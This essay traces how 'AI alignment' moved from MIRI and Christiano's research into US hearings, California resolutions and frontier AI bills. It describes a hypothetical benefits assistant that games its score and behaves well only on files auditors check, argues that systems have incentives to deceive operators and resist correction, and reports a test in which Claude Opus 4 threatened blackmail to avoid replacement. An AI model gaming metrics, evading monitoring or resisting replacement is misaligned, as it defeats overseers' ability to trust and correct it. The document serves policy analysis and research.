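# How the meaning of AI alignment shifted as the term entered policy discourse

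## The research meanings of alignment

AI alignment is agreement between an artificial intelligence system and some standard, such as the intentions of its builders or the values of the people it affects. Researchers adopted the word in the mid-2010s to discuss the worry that a very capable system might pursue an aim its makers never intended. Since about 2021 the word has also appeared in national strategies, legislators' speeches, agency guidance, an international declaration and European law, often with a different meaning. People who share the original worry disagree over whether this wider use helped them or let governments talk about alignment without talking about the danger. Judging this requires knowing what researchers meant by the word, and the record of their usage is messier than complaints about its misuse suggest.

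### The problem behind the word

A hypothetical benefits office buys an automated assistant that reads applications for housing support, asks applicants for missing documents and closes each file with a decision. The office wants quick, correct decisions. Nobody can write "correct" as a formula, so the contractor trains the assistant on a score a computer can calculate, which is the number of files closed per day minus a penalty for each successful appeal.

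Training favours whatever raises the score. Suppose a contractor defines the score used to train an office's assistant for handling applications. The assistant asks poor applicants for one bank statement after another until some give up. Their files close as "withdrawn", and because nobody appeals a withdrawal, the score rises and the office's monthly figures look excellent. The assistant is working without malfunction and is very good at what the contractor specified, but the contractor didn't specify what the office wanted.

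Small versions of this occurred long before the concern about benefits offices. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) recounts a case from 2002, in which a search algorithm was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that left out those computers.

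Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) argue in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a more capable system can do less of what its programmers wanted, because a system that is better at finding unexpected solutions is also better at finding loopholes. They add that programmers who discover that a system has the wrong objective will want to repair it. A system able to represent that fact has a reason to hide the defect, because its current objective will be poorly achieved once somebody replaces it.

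In the benefits office, a more capable successor might learn to predict which files the auditors will sample. It would score best by handling those files impeccably and treating the rest as before. It wouldn't need to be hostile towards the auditors to do this, because correction lowers its score. Soares and Fallenstein extend the argument to systems smarter than any human. They write that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so such a system would by default have incentives to acquire resources, deceive its operators and resist changes to itself. Taken far enough, this behaviour leads to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system. Both papers are research agendas, and their arguments are based on incentives and toy cases.

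### From "friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

The problem now called alignment first had other names. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history, describes its mission as building safe advanced AI. The institute used the term "friendly AI" for AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it can make plans in the real world. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom preferred the term "the control problem". He treated it as a principal-agent problem, asking how the people who build a superintelligent system can keep it from acting against their interests.

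Drafts of MIRI's research agenda switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November 2014, according to MIRI's Rob Bensinger in the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Bensinger recalls that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had suggested the word. But Russell denied having coined the name when another participant in the discussion asked him in person, so it is not quite settled who did.

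Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* points to an earlier use of the word by the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, who in 1976 wrote of "misalignment" between what people do and what their culture expects of them. The post takes this to be exactly what AI researchers now mean, which is only partly right. Stokes and Hewitt's sense covers complaints that a machine's conduct violates social norms, but not the assistant that games its score, whose problem is the goal it pursues, whether or not people disapprove of its conduct. The parallel does help to explain why the social reading comes so easily to people who have not read MIRI's papers.

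Russell wrote of *value* alignment. In late 2014, in a passage that Taylor and colleagues quote, he warned that a system's objective "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". The central point of his 2015 essay for the website Edge is that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". A machine can be very good at maximising the wrong thing. He proposed that machines learn human values by watching what people do. For example, a household robot sees its owner make coffee in the morning and infers something about the value of coffee. Russell was concerned about dangers that could end the human species, but he also gave what he called a much more immediate reason for the research, which was that domestic robots and self-driving cars would have to share a good part of the human value system.

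MIRI dropped the word "value" from "value alignment". According to Bensinger, his colleagues did not want readers to mistake teaching a machine human values for the whole alignment problem. He also found the phrase confusing because it can suggest that humans and machines each have values that need to be reconciled.

The noun phrase "AI alignment" came later. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, date its first appearance to around 2016. In May of that year Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford with the phrase in its title, and Taylor and colleagues used it in their agenda. In 2014 an aligned system meant one that pursued "beneficial" goals, but Taylor and colleagues asked how to keep a system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators". The same word was now used for a different standard, which had moved from what is good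 for people to what is good for whoever runs the machine.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, narrowed the meaning of alignment further. He had written about "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "AI alignment", partly because some people disliked the older term. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) gave the definition that many researchers still use: an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared A to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, and still be aligned, because the definition covers motive but not knowledge or skill. It also doesn't address what H ought to want.

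By this test, a benefits assistant that misreads payslips is clumsy but aligned, and so is one that applies last year's income limit because it believes the office wants it to. The assistant that wears applicants down is not aligned. Christiano admitted that the definition is "extremely imprecise", since nobody knows quite what it means for a machine to try. A system's training objective does not settle what it is trying to do. Christiano pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but that does not make reproductive success what humans aim for. Similarly, a contractor who trains an assistant to close files cannot be sure that the assistant will pursue that goal. By the time of a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano was using the more specific name "intent alignment".

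Meanwhile, the general term "AI alignment" spread through institutions. The chronology in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion, begins with a newsletter in April 2018 and the opening of the Alignment Forum that July. It ends with Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, a book for general readers published in October 2020.

### A dispute over the first meaning

Researchers have argued at length, mostly in comment threads, about the scope of the term "alignment." People who complain that policymakers have stretched the term assume that its scope was once settled.

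The case that "alignment" originally had a broad meaning rests on a few texts. Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* (2015), an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, applied the term to the whole research topic of developing advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The entry also put debates about how fast an AI might gain capability under this term. It was created in March 2015 and last revised in January 2017, so the wording is certain for 2017 but only likely for 2015. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, a call for research proposals that was online by 2017, also used the term broadly, to mean "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". If "alignment" simply replaced the older term "friendly AI", it inherited a meaning that covered everything needed for a good result, including the puzzle of what people really value.

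The argument that "alignment" originally had a narrow meaning draws on some of the same authors. The 2014 definition concerns the goals a system pursues. In the abstract of his Stanford talk, *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked "what goals should we point them at?" Even in the broad Arbital entry, in the version that LessWrong now hosts, he compares alignment to pointing a rocket in a particular direction once it has been built. Christiano adds that nearly all the problems people filed under the broad heading were about a system's goals anyway.

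Christiano also thinks the broad definition is bad, regardless of how old it is. Better predictions lead to better outcomes, so work on prediction would count as alignment, as would work on fairness if fairness matters to the future. Almost everyone in AI believes their work does some good and could claim the label, and people who define the word this broadly can hardly object when others give it a new meaning. His opponents answer that the narrow definition also causes trouble, because it makes some problems look less urgent by classing them as mere "competence" rather than "alignment". Their examples include helping people work out what they value and protecting them from manipulation by machines. Christiano conceded part of this. He agreed that a definition is a poor way to set research priorities, and he regretted having defended his own by saying that it left out the less urgent problems.

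Those who favour a broad meaning are right that wide uses appeared early, including one by Christiano. But Christiano's call for proposals limited funding to existential risk from AI with irreversible unintended effects on society, as opposed to short-term problems. Russell's household robots appear in an essay about what happens when decision-making improves faster than the objective behind it. These early texts all link the word to machines whose growing ability makes a wrong objective dangerous. The main choice for later users was whether to keep that link, more than which definition to adopt. Meanwhile, some researchers had come to use "alignment" for the whole effort to prevent human extinction by AI, a habit David Krueger has criticised.

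### Language models and alignment as a product property

For its first few years the word stayed with people who thought about future systems. Language models carried it to everyone else.

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. It could summarise, translate and answer questions, but only with careful prompting. A user who typed "List the papers I need for a housing claim" might get the list, or several more requests in the same style, because on a web page one such line often follows another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues including Christiano, described this problem in the vocabulary of alignment research. It called the training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word is different from following the user's instructions, and it described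 models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users".

Their remedy had three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they trained the language model to maximise a reward based on that prediction. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time.

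In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying customers. It announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that this was the first time its alignment research had gone into a product. Alignment now had the features of a product property. It came in degrees, so one model could be "more aligned" than another, and it made the product better to use, a benefit nobody had promised from research on superintelligence. Raters could measure it, suppliers could advertise it, and buyers, such as a benefits office choosing an assistant, could ask for it and get it.

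One can read InstructGPT as a case of intent alignment in Christiano's sense. OpenAI said that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, using under 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. If GPT-3 could already follow instructions but did so only after this training, the training seems to have redirected the model more than it added skill. Jha and colleagues still classify InstructGPT under plain reliability because, they argue, the researchers aligned observable behaviour on tasks. Their reading fits the measurement better, since raters compare outputs. Two models that gave identical answers would score the same even if, say, one had learned to please raters and the other to help users.

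Ouyang and colleagues also widened what "intention" covers. They wrote that users have explicit intentions, such as having an instruction carried out, and implicit ones, such as truthfulness and the avoidance of bias, toxicity and other harm, including harm to society and the environment. This definition counted social values as part of what the user wants, but the experiment shows how much the two can differ. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text (21% against 41%), but it did not significantly improve on two standard tests of social bias. The researchers acknowledged that they had matched the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values". OpenAI called the models "far from fully aligned or fully safe", though people tend to drop such qualifications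 when a term spreads.

### Two questions and four senses

Jha and colleagues observe that "aligned" expresses a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what must be aligned and to what. Researchers give different answers to both questions, and the paper sorts these answers into three concepts.

In the first, *task reliability*, an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones. In the second, *social judiciousness*, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where it is actually used, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. This can happen even when the system works as its designers wished, as when a recommendation system maximises clicks and feeds polarisation. *Takeover avoidance*, which descends from MIRI, concerns what a highly capable system is optimising for,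 and whether that target would lead it to conceal its objective and escape human interference. Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one of these can set back another.

These concepts correspond roughly to three senses of alignment that also occur in policy documents: performance, values and intent. Government documents also use a fourth, administrative sense. Officials have long described one policy as "aligned with" another, and they describe AI policies this way too. In this sense, the term applies to policies rather than AI systems. The benefits office example can illustrate a failure of alignment in each of the four senses.

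| Sense | What must be aligned | With what | A failure in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The system's behaviour on its task | The task it has to do | The assistant misreads payslips and miscalculates awards |
| Intent | The system's own aims | What its developers or users intend | The assistant wears applicants down so that files close |
| Values | The system's conduct and effects in use | The values of a society, a government or humanity | The assistant refuses valid claims from one ethnic group more often |
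| Administrative | A policy, standard or programme | Another policy, standard or programme | The office's purchasing rules contradict the national AI framework |

A system can succeed in one row and fail in the next. The assistant that exhausts applicants may still read every payslip perfectly. Suppose a minister wants to save money by making claims hard to complete, and orders an assistant that does this. The assistant's aims match its user's, so it passes in the intent sense, but most people would say it fails in the values sense. Either assistant could also have a certificate stating that its documentation is aligned with the national framework.

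The match with Jha and colleagues' concepts is loose in two places. First, takeover avoidance depends on whether a system's target is *desirable*, whereas alignment in the intent sense depends on whether anyone *intended* it. A powerful system that faithfully helped its owner seize a country would be aligned in the intent sense but would fail at takeover avoidance. The exhausting assistant is misaligned in the intent sense but poses no threat of takeover. Second, and more troublesome for a reader of documents, Jha and colleagues also use the developers' intentions as the standard for task reliability. The performance and intent senses therefore share a standard and differ only in whether it applies to measurable behaviour or underlying aims, so a phrase like "aligned with human intent" could refer to either.

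### Control and assurance

People also confuse alignment with two related things that a government can want. One is control, the ability to oversee and restrain a system whether or not it is aligned. Christiano, in a postscript to his 2018 essay, described the control problem as coping with an AI that may have different preferences from its operator, and alignment as one approach to that problem, which avoids the difference in the first place. Locking the AI in a secure box is a form of control but not of alignment. In the benefits office, control means that the assistant cannot issue payments without a caseworker's approval and that a supervisor can switch it off and reopen its files. Such restraints may limit the damage a misaligned assistant does, but even a perfectly aligned assistant might have no off switch.

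Some researchers used "alignment" more broadly. MIRI's usage included boxing and limits on capability, on the view that anything that helps get good outcomes from a powerful system is part of the alignment problem.

The other related concept is assurance, meaning evidence that a system really is aligned. Soares and Fallenstein raised it in the same paragraph as their definition, writing that confidence is not justified when a system merely seems to meet the challenge, and that one also needs to understand why it should work. A clean record in testing is not enough, because the auditor-predicting assistant would produce one too.

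A legislature can require an off switch or an outside audit, but it cannot make a machine's aims match anyone's by decree. Some of the most serious provisions on misaligned systems may therefore cover shutdown, monitoring and testing without ever using the word "alignment".

### How to read a policy document

Searching for the word "alignment" is therefore a poor test of whether a government has taken up the problem. It is better to record separately which sense each use of the word has in a document and whether the document addresses loss of control, whatever terms it uses.

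Many uses of "alignment" are easy to classify. A plan to align a chatbot so that it answers claimants' questions accurately uses the performance sense. Funding for research into whether advanced models secretly pursue goals their developers did not give them supports alignment in the intent sense. "AI aligned with democratic values" uses the values sense, and "procurement aligned with the national framework" uses the administrative sense.

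Some documents do not make clear which sense of alignment they mean. Stanford HAI's *What is AI Alignment?*, a glossary entry from a university institute that also teaches policymakers, defines alignment as matching a system's goals and behaviour to "our values, rules, and intentions". An official who borrows this definition borrows three senses at once. In such cases, the measures a document goes on to propose are the best guide to its meaning. If it demands accuracy tests, it is using the performance sense. Public consultation or bias audits point to the values sense, and a search for concealed objectives points to the intent sense. Where the measures support two readings, the document should be recorded as "ambiguous", with both readings noted. Assigning every ambiguous case to the intent sense would make policymakers look more worried about misalignment than they were, and assigning them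 all to the values sense would bias the data toward the charge of diversion.

The second record also needs a strict criterion. A document addresses loss of control if some passage discusses the possibility that people could become unable to correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. General praise of human oversight is not enough. For example, a rule that a caseworker must review every refusal of benefits guards against error, but its drafters could have written it without considering a system that resists correction. It is also worth recording whether the passage only mentions the danger or also sets out a response, such as a duty, a test or a budget.

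Together the two records give four kinds of document.

| | Loss of control present | Loss of control absent |
|---|---|---|
| **"Alignment" present** | A strategy funds alignment research because advanced systems might evade oversight | Guidance asks for chatbots "aligned with public values" and requires only bias tests |
| **"Alignment" absent** | A bill requires a shutdown capability for models that might escape their developers' control | A purchasing rule covers data protection and price |

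Documents whose writers were diverted from loss of control by the broad sense of "alignment" would appear in the upper right cell, but a document's presence there is not by itself evidence of diversion. The drafters of a rule on benefits chatbots, for example, may never have planned to address loss of control, in which case the word did not divert them from it. Changes over time are better evidence, such as an author who stops writing about loss of control after adopting the broad sense, or one who first meets the word in that sense and later begins writing about loss of control.

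## Speeches, hearings and bills in American legislatures

American legislators first encountered the term through witnesses. On 30 November 2016 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Its chairman, Ted Cruz, thought it was Congress's first hearing on AI, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016). One witness was Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. In his testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he wrote that as systems gain autonomy, the values guiding their decisions should be "aligned with the values of people and with greater society". His example was a self-driving car that has to weigh the risk to its passengers against the risk to pedestrians.

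Horvitz was using "alignment" in the values sense. He discussed machines that do things nobody intended in a different part of the testimony, on safety and robustness, where he wrote of "costly, unintended actions" and mentioned fears that smart systems might alter their own operating parameters. So in the earliest congressional use of the word found so far, an AI researcher had already put the word and the original worry under separate headings.

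Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified at the same hearing. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he urged government and industry to coordinate on safety and pointed senators to a roadmap for safety research, but he did not use any form of "align". The Register (2016) reported that the committee raised the long-term danger by citing Elon Musk, who had compared building AI to "summoning the demon".

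A year later seven members of the House, including Ted Lieu of California, introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*. The bill defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical future system that appears to match or exceed human intelligence in its thinking, emotional conduct and dealings with others, and proposed a committee to advise on AGI. It did not use the word "alignment". The committee's long list of topics ran from jobs and bias to privacy and rural opportunity, but did not include whether such a system would do what people wanted.

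In April 2018, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, described the idea of alignment to a House subcommittee without using the word. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) said that AI developers should use safety techniques so that systems act "in line with the intentions of their operators". This is close to the definition of alignment that Christiano, his colleague at OpenAI, published the same year. Clark also attached OpenAI's charter, which uses the phrase "value-aligned" to describe a rival AI project that OpenAI would be willing to help. A search for "aligned" would therefore find the charter's phrase but miss Clark's statement about operators' intentions.

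### California's resolution

In January 2017 a group of AI researchers, economists, lawyers, ethicists and philosophers met at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles for AI. The California legislature endorsed all of them in 2018 in a resolution, ACR 215. Members introduced it on 5 April and the Senate passed it on 30 August, according to the legislative record for *ACR 215* (2018). The vote was unanimous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

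Under the tenth principle, "Value Alignment", developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values". Goals belong to the intent sense of alignment, human values are the standard of the values sense, and "assured" implies a need for evidence. The text that the California Legislature adopted, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), also lists as an unanswered research question which set of values AI should be aligned with. It calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" and for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves.

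The resolution appears to be the earliest text in which a legislature itself endorsed alignment as an aim for AI systems, though an older one may turn up in another state. The word had already appeared in a legislature's records almost two years earlier, in Horvitz's testimony. Legislators chose none of the resolution's wording. They approved a ready-made list of 23 principles in one vote, which is poor evidence that any of them had the tenth in mind, let alone that they had picked a meaning for it.

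A later, nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, gives a better idea of how they read it. Assembly member Hoover introduced ACR 96 in June 2023, two weeks after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hoover said the resolution would help ensure that people use AI in a way that "aligns with the highest ethical standards". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a staff analysis, quotes the extinction statement and notes that the measure "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in it. Yet the twenty-first principle, reproduced on the previous page of the analysis, mentions existential risks. Nobody registered support or opposition. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to none, and the last action listed in the record for *ACR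 96* (2023) is its referral to a Senate committee that August.

Here readers clearly took "alignment" to be about values while also paying little attention to the catastrophic part of the text. That inattention is hard to attribute to the word itself, because the principles on privacy, liberty and shared prosperity outnumber those on catastrophe, and a hurried reader would take away general ethics whatever the tenth principle was called.

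### Schumer's speech of June 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, presented his SAFE Innovation Framework for AI legislation on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SAFE stood for security, accountability, "foundations" (meaning democracy and civil rights) and explainability. Schumer placed innovation above all four, calling it the "north star".

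In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer brought up alignment when discussing foundations. He warned that unless people "program these algorithms to align with our values", the algorithms "could be used to undermine our democratic foundations", especially elections. The wording "could be used" implies human misuse, as do his examples: campaigns that fabricate footage of an opponent, operators who use chatbots to target millions of individual voters, and a Chinese Communist Party that writes the rules for everyone else. In each case, a person does the harm and the system does what it is told. A video generator that produces exactly the fake its user ordered is aligned in the sense of following the user's intent. Schumer wanted it to refuse, which would require alignment with values rather than with that intent.

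A few sentences later he called for "guardrails that align with democracy". Here the rules have to match something, which brings the phrase nearer to the administrative sense. The word appeared for the third and last time in a list of topics for the "AI Insight Forums", a series of meetings where senators would hear from experts. One item was "Transparency, explainability & alignment", and two places above it was "Guarding against doomsday scenarios". In the CSIS (2023) transcript, he reads the topics aloud in the same order.

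Schumer never defined "alignment" in this list, so his use of the term is ambiguous. There are two reasons to think his office may not have detached it from the danger it used to name. First, he had not dropped the subject of control, since the "real dangers" at the start of his speech included "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether". He did not elaborate, so this could mean a machine that resists correction or only a government that falls behind. Second, it makes sense to list explainability beside alignment, even by the standards of people who fear the worst from AI. Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2014 that confidence in a system requires understanding why it should work. Schumer complained that AI is a "black box" and that even experts cannot always tell why it gives the answers it does. He mainly wanted users to learn where an answer came from, but finding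 concealed objectives also requires understanding how a system produces its answers.

### The December forum

The forum on the subject took place on 6 December 2023 under the title "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The title grouped alignment with doomsday scenarios rather than with transparency and explainability, as before.

This shows that by December the organisers thought the two topics could be discussed in one session, and that they were willing to invite people who regard them as one topic. The guests included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the term had taken hold in 2014. The organisers' reason for moving the word is unclear. They may have learned in the meantime how researchers use it. Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) records that Stuart Russell had testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July,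 along with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The organisers may equally have combined topics because they had ten to cover and too little time. The commas in the title may also mean that it lists three separate topics. A change of title, whoever made it, is not evidence that Schumer now meant something different by programming algorithms to align with our values.

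Schumer held a forum on loss of control after June, which is some evidence that speaking of alignment in the values sense did not draw politicians away from that risk. But he had planned a session on doomsday from the start, so the broad usage did not prompt the forum either.

### Three statements to the forum

Participants submitted written statements, and three of them show what people did with the word once the Senate had put it in a title.

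Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, used "align" in two senses in her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. She began by thanking the senators for the chance to discuss how to ensure that AI "aligns with its designers' goals", which is the intent sense. When she turned to the dangers, she described the alignment problem as one of systems that do not "align" with human values and so might launch weapons, or refuse to launch them. The two senses can conflict, since many people would say that a system that refused an order to fire had served human values even though it had failed its designers.

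Most of Omaar's statement was about rhetoric. The investor Ian Hogarth had called superintelligent machines "God-like AI", and Omaar thought such language prejudged the debate. She compared the alarm to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would produce a black hole and destroy the Earth. Serious physicists had published papers on the possibility, but the collider ran without destroying the Earth, and stopping the research would have been a mistake.

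The comparison shows that credentialed people can lend weight to a groundless fear, but it does not show whether this fear is groundless, and Omaar did not claim to know. She wanted better information because some experts warn about AGI, others dismiss it, and policymakers cannot tell who is right. She thought alignment research was too young to have a consensus worth reporting, so she rejected a body modelled on the UN's climate panel. She proposed instead an institute modelled on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to agree on what AGI is, devise tests for it and prepare a plan in case somebody builds it. The proposal would cost little, and both a sceptic and a worrier could support it. Its weakness is that the tests would detect AGI only once it exists, and would be of little use if it could already hide from its testers.

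Janet Haven directed Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of automated systems. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) accurately defined alignment, as the industry uses the term, as the goal of making systems behave as their developers intended. She argued that systems "can be perfectly aligned with malign purposes of developers or governments", and that better alignment techniques would not prevent this. An example would be a minister who orders a benefits office's assistant to make claims hard to complete. Aligned systems can also serve a company's profits at the public's expense. Haven therefore urged Congress to take "a more expansive view", ask whose values the systems follow, and require developers to consult the communities affected.

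Haven also argued that AI was already doing damage in medical treatment, benefits decisions and policing, and that Congress should not be distracted by fears about an uncontrollable superintelligence, which she called "unprovable and unfalsifiable". She contrasted superintelligence with nuclear weapons, whose effects everyone had seen. She thought mandatory testing, impact assessments, human review and the option not to use a system at all would help now and would also catch new dangers as they emerged.

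The last claim is partly right. As she pointed out, researchers learned through testing that models could help design new poisons. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the charge of unfalsifiability, since evidence can accumulate about a danger that tests can detect. Present and future remedies also stop overlapping when systems behave differently while someone is checking. An impact assessment would find no problems with the assistant that predicts which files the auditors will open.

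In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Malo Bourgon (2023), the chief executive of MIRI, used the word "align" as his institute always had, writing that people need "the ability to direct, or align, AI systems to want what we want". He argued that once researchers automate a task such as chess, machines soon surpass the best humans at it, and he saw no reason why science, persuasion and planning how to gain power would be different. He added that humans have driven other species to extinction without hating them, simply because human goals conflicted with those species' interests. In his account, developers "grow" modern systems more than they build them and cannot interpret the trillions of numbers inside, so they cannot be sure what a smarter-than-human system would want. MIRI had worked on this problem for over a decade and judged humanity to be "nowhere near" a solution.

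Bourgon writes in his summary that a loss-of-control scenario "will result" from building such systems with current understanding, but further down he calls it the "likely outcome". His argument better supports the weaker claim. Chess has clear rules and a clear winner, and extrapolating from chess to political strategy requires more than noting that both are tasks. He conceded that the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat.

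He asked the Senate for licences for frontier developers, compulsory evaluations with a power to halt development, a registry of advanced chips, and an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe. Although his organisation was the one most attached to the word "alignment", these measures would control the people building AI rather than determine an AI's goals.

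All three writers used alignment in the intent sense at least once, and all three discussed losing control of AI. They disagreed about how likely that was and what deserved attention first. Haven comes closest to what critics of the broad meaning have in mind, because she argues both for a broader meaning and for putting present harms ahead of doomsday. But she gave separate reasons for each position, and nothing suggests that a vague word misled her.

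Fidutam, a civil society group, blurred the meaning of alignment in a different way in its *AI Insight Forum Statement*, submitted to the same series of forums. Its members wrote that solving biased policing, misinformation or mass surveillance "will invariably support the development of human-aligned AI". They gave no mechanism, and it is hard to think of one that would work on a system with concealed aims. They also broadened "doomsday" to include a democracy worn down by algorithmic injustice and underpaid data workers. With both terms used this broadly, a reader can agree with the whole statement without encountering the original alignment problem.

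### The House hearing of June 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) spent part of a hearing about China on 25 June 2025 discussing the risk of losing control of AI, as recorded in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, showed a film clip of what he called "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told members that America was in two races, one with China and another towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of the systems they built. Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to measure "loss of control risk". He also mentioned the architects of these systems "summoning the demon", a phrase of Musk's that had come up in Congress nine years earlier.

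Clark also returned, now as a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that AI systems "can carry out actions which are not intended by their creators" and described a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to expose the affair. Clark added that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, and that nobody had yet seen this behaviour outside such extreme experiments. This is some of the evidence that Haven had found lacking in 2023, though it comes from a scenario written to provoke the behaviour.

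In roughly the first third of the hearing, up to Representative LaHood's turn to ask questions, speakers used the noun "alignment" once and the adjective "aligned" once. Clark said that the Chinese company DeepSeek "tests for alignment with CCP doctrine". Krishnamoorthi promised an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI "to be aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to humans. In the same part of the hearing, speakers referred four times to AI that escapes or might escape human control.

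DeepSeek's developers presumably meant their model to follow Party doctrine, so it counts as aligned by Christiano's definition, and Clark was objecting to the values themselves. Krishnamoorthi's phrase is as broad as Schumer's, but he used it moments after showing an army of machines in revolt, to explain how Congress should prevent one. A coder who saw only his sentence about human values would group it with Schumer's remark on elections and misunderstand what worried him.

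Clark explained the same problem to the same chamber in 2018 and 2025, referring first to the intentions of operators and later to the intentions of creators. He did not use the word "alignment" in either explanation. Perhaps he thought plain words would work better on politicians, and in 2025 they did. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the blackmail test and about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers them. When Clark tried to reassure him, Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda of Hawaii calling superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now".

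One morning is limited evidence. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the whole recording and found that most of the talk was about democracy, authoritarianism and winning. He commented that "no one has any idea how to ensure" the alignment that the promised bill would demand.

### Bills and laws on frontier AI

Legislators who had to turn concerns about alignment into enforceable text mostly described events. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal testing programme for advanced AI. In the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, they based the need for it on the prospect that AI "advances toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". Their key term, "loss-of-control scenario", covers cases in which a system subverts oversight or shutdown, or pursues goals other than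 those its designers or operators intended.

The second of these is misalignment in the intent sense, under another name. The drafters included it as part of loss of control, which makes that term broader than it appears. The assistant that wears applicants down until their files close would qualify because it pursues a goal nobody intended, even though any supervisor could quickly switch it off.

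California went beyond resolutions the same month, when SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law. The catastrophic risks that large developers must plan for include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The incidents they must report include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. MIRI's researchers had warned in 2016 of systems that hide their conduct from the people checking them, and SB 53 describes this behavior without using MIRI's term, "alignment". New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, similarly counts as a safety incident a model acting on its own in ways no user requested, where that raises the risk of very serious harm.

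The most direct proposal in Congress in 2026 is the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. The companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to "shut down, throttle or suspend" their systems, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Beall supported the bill, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

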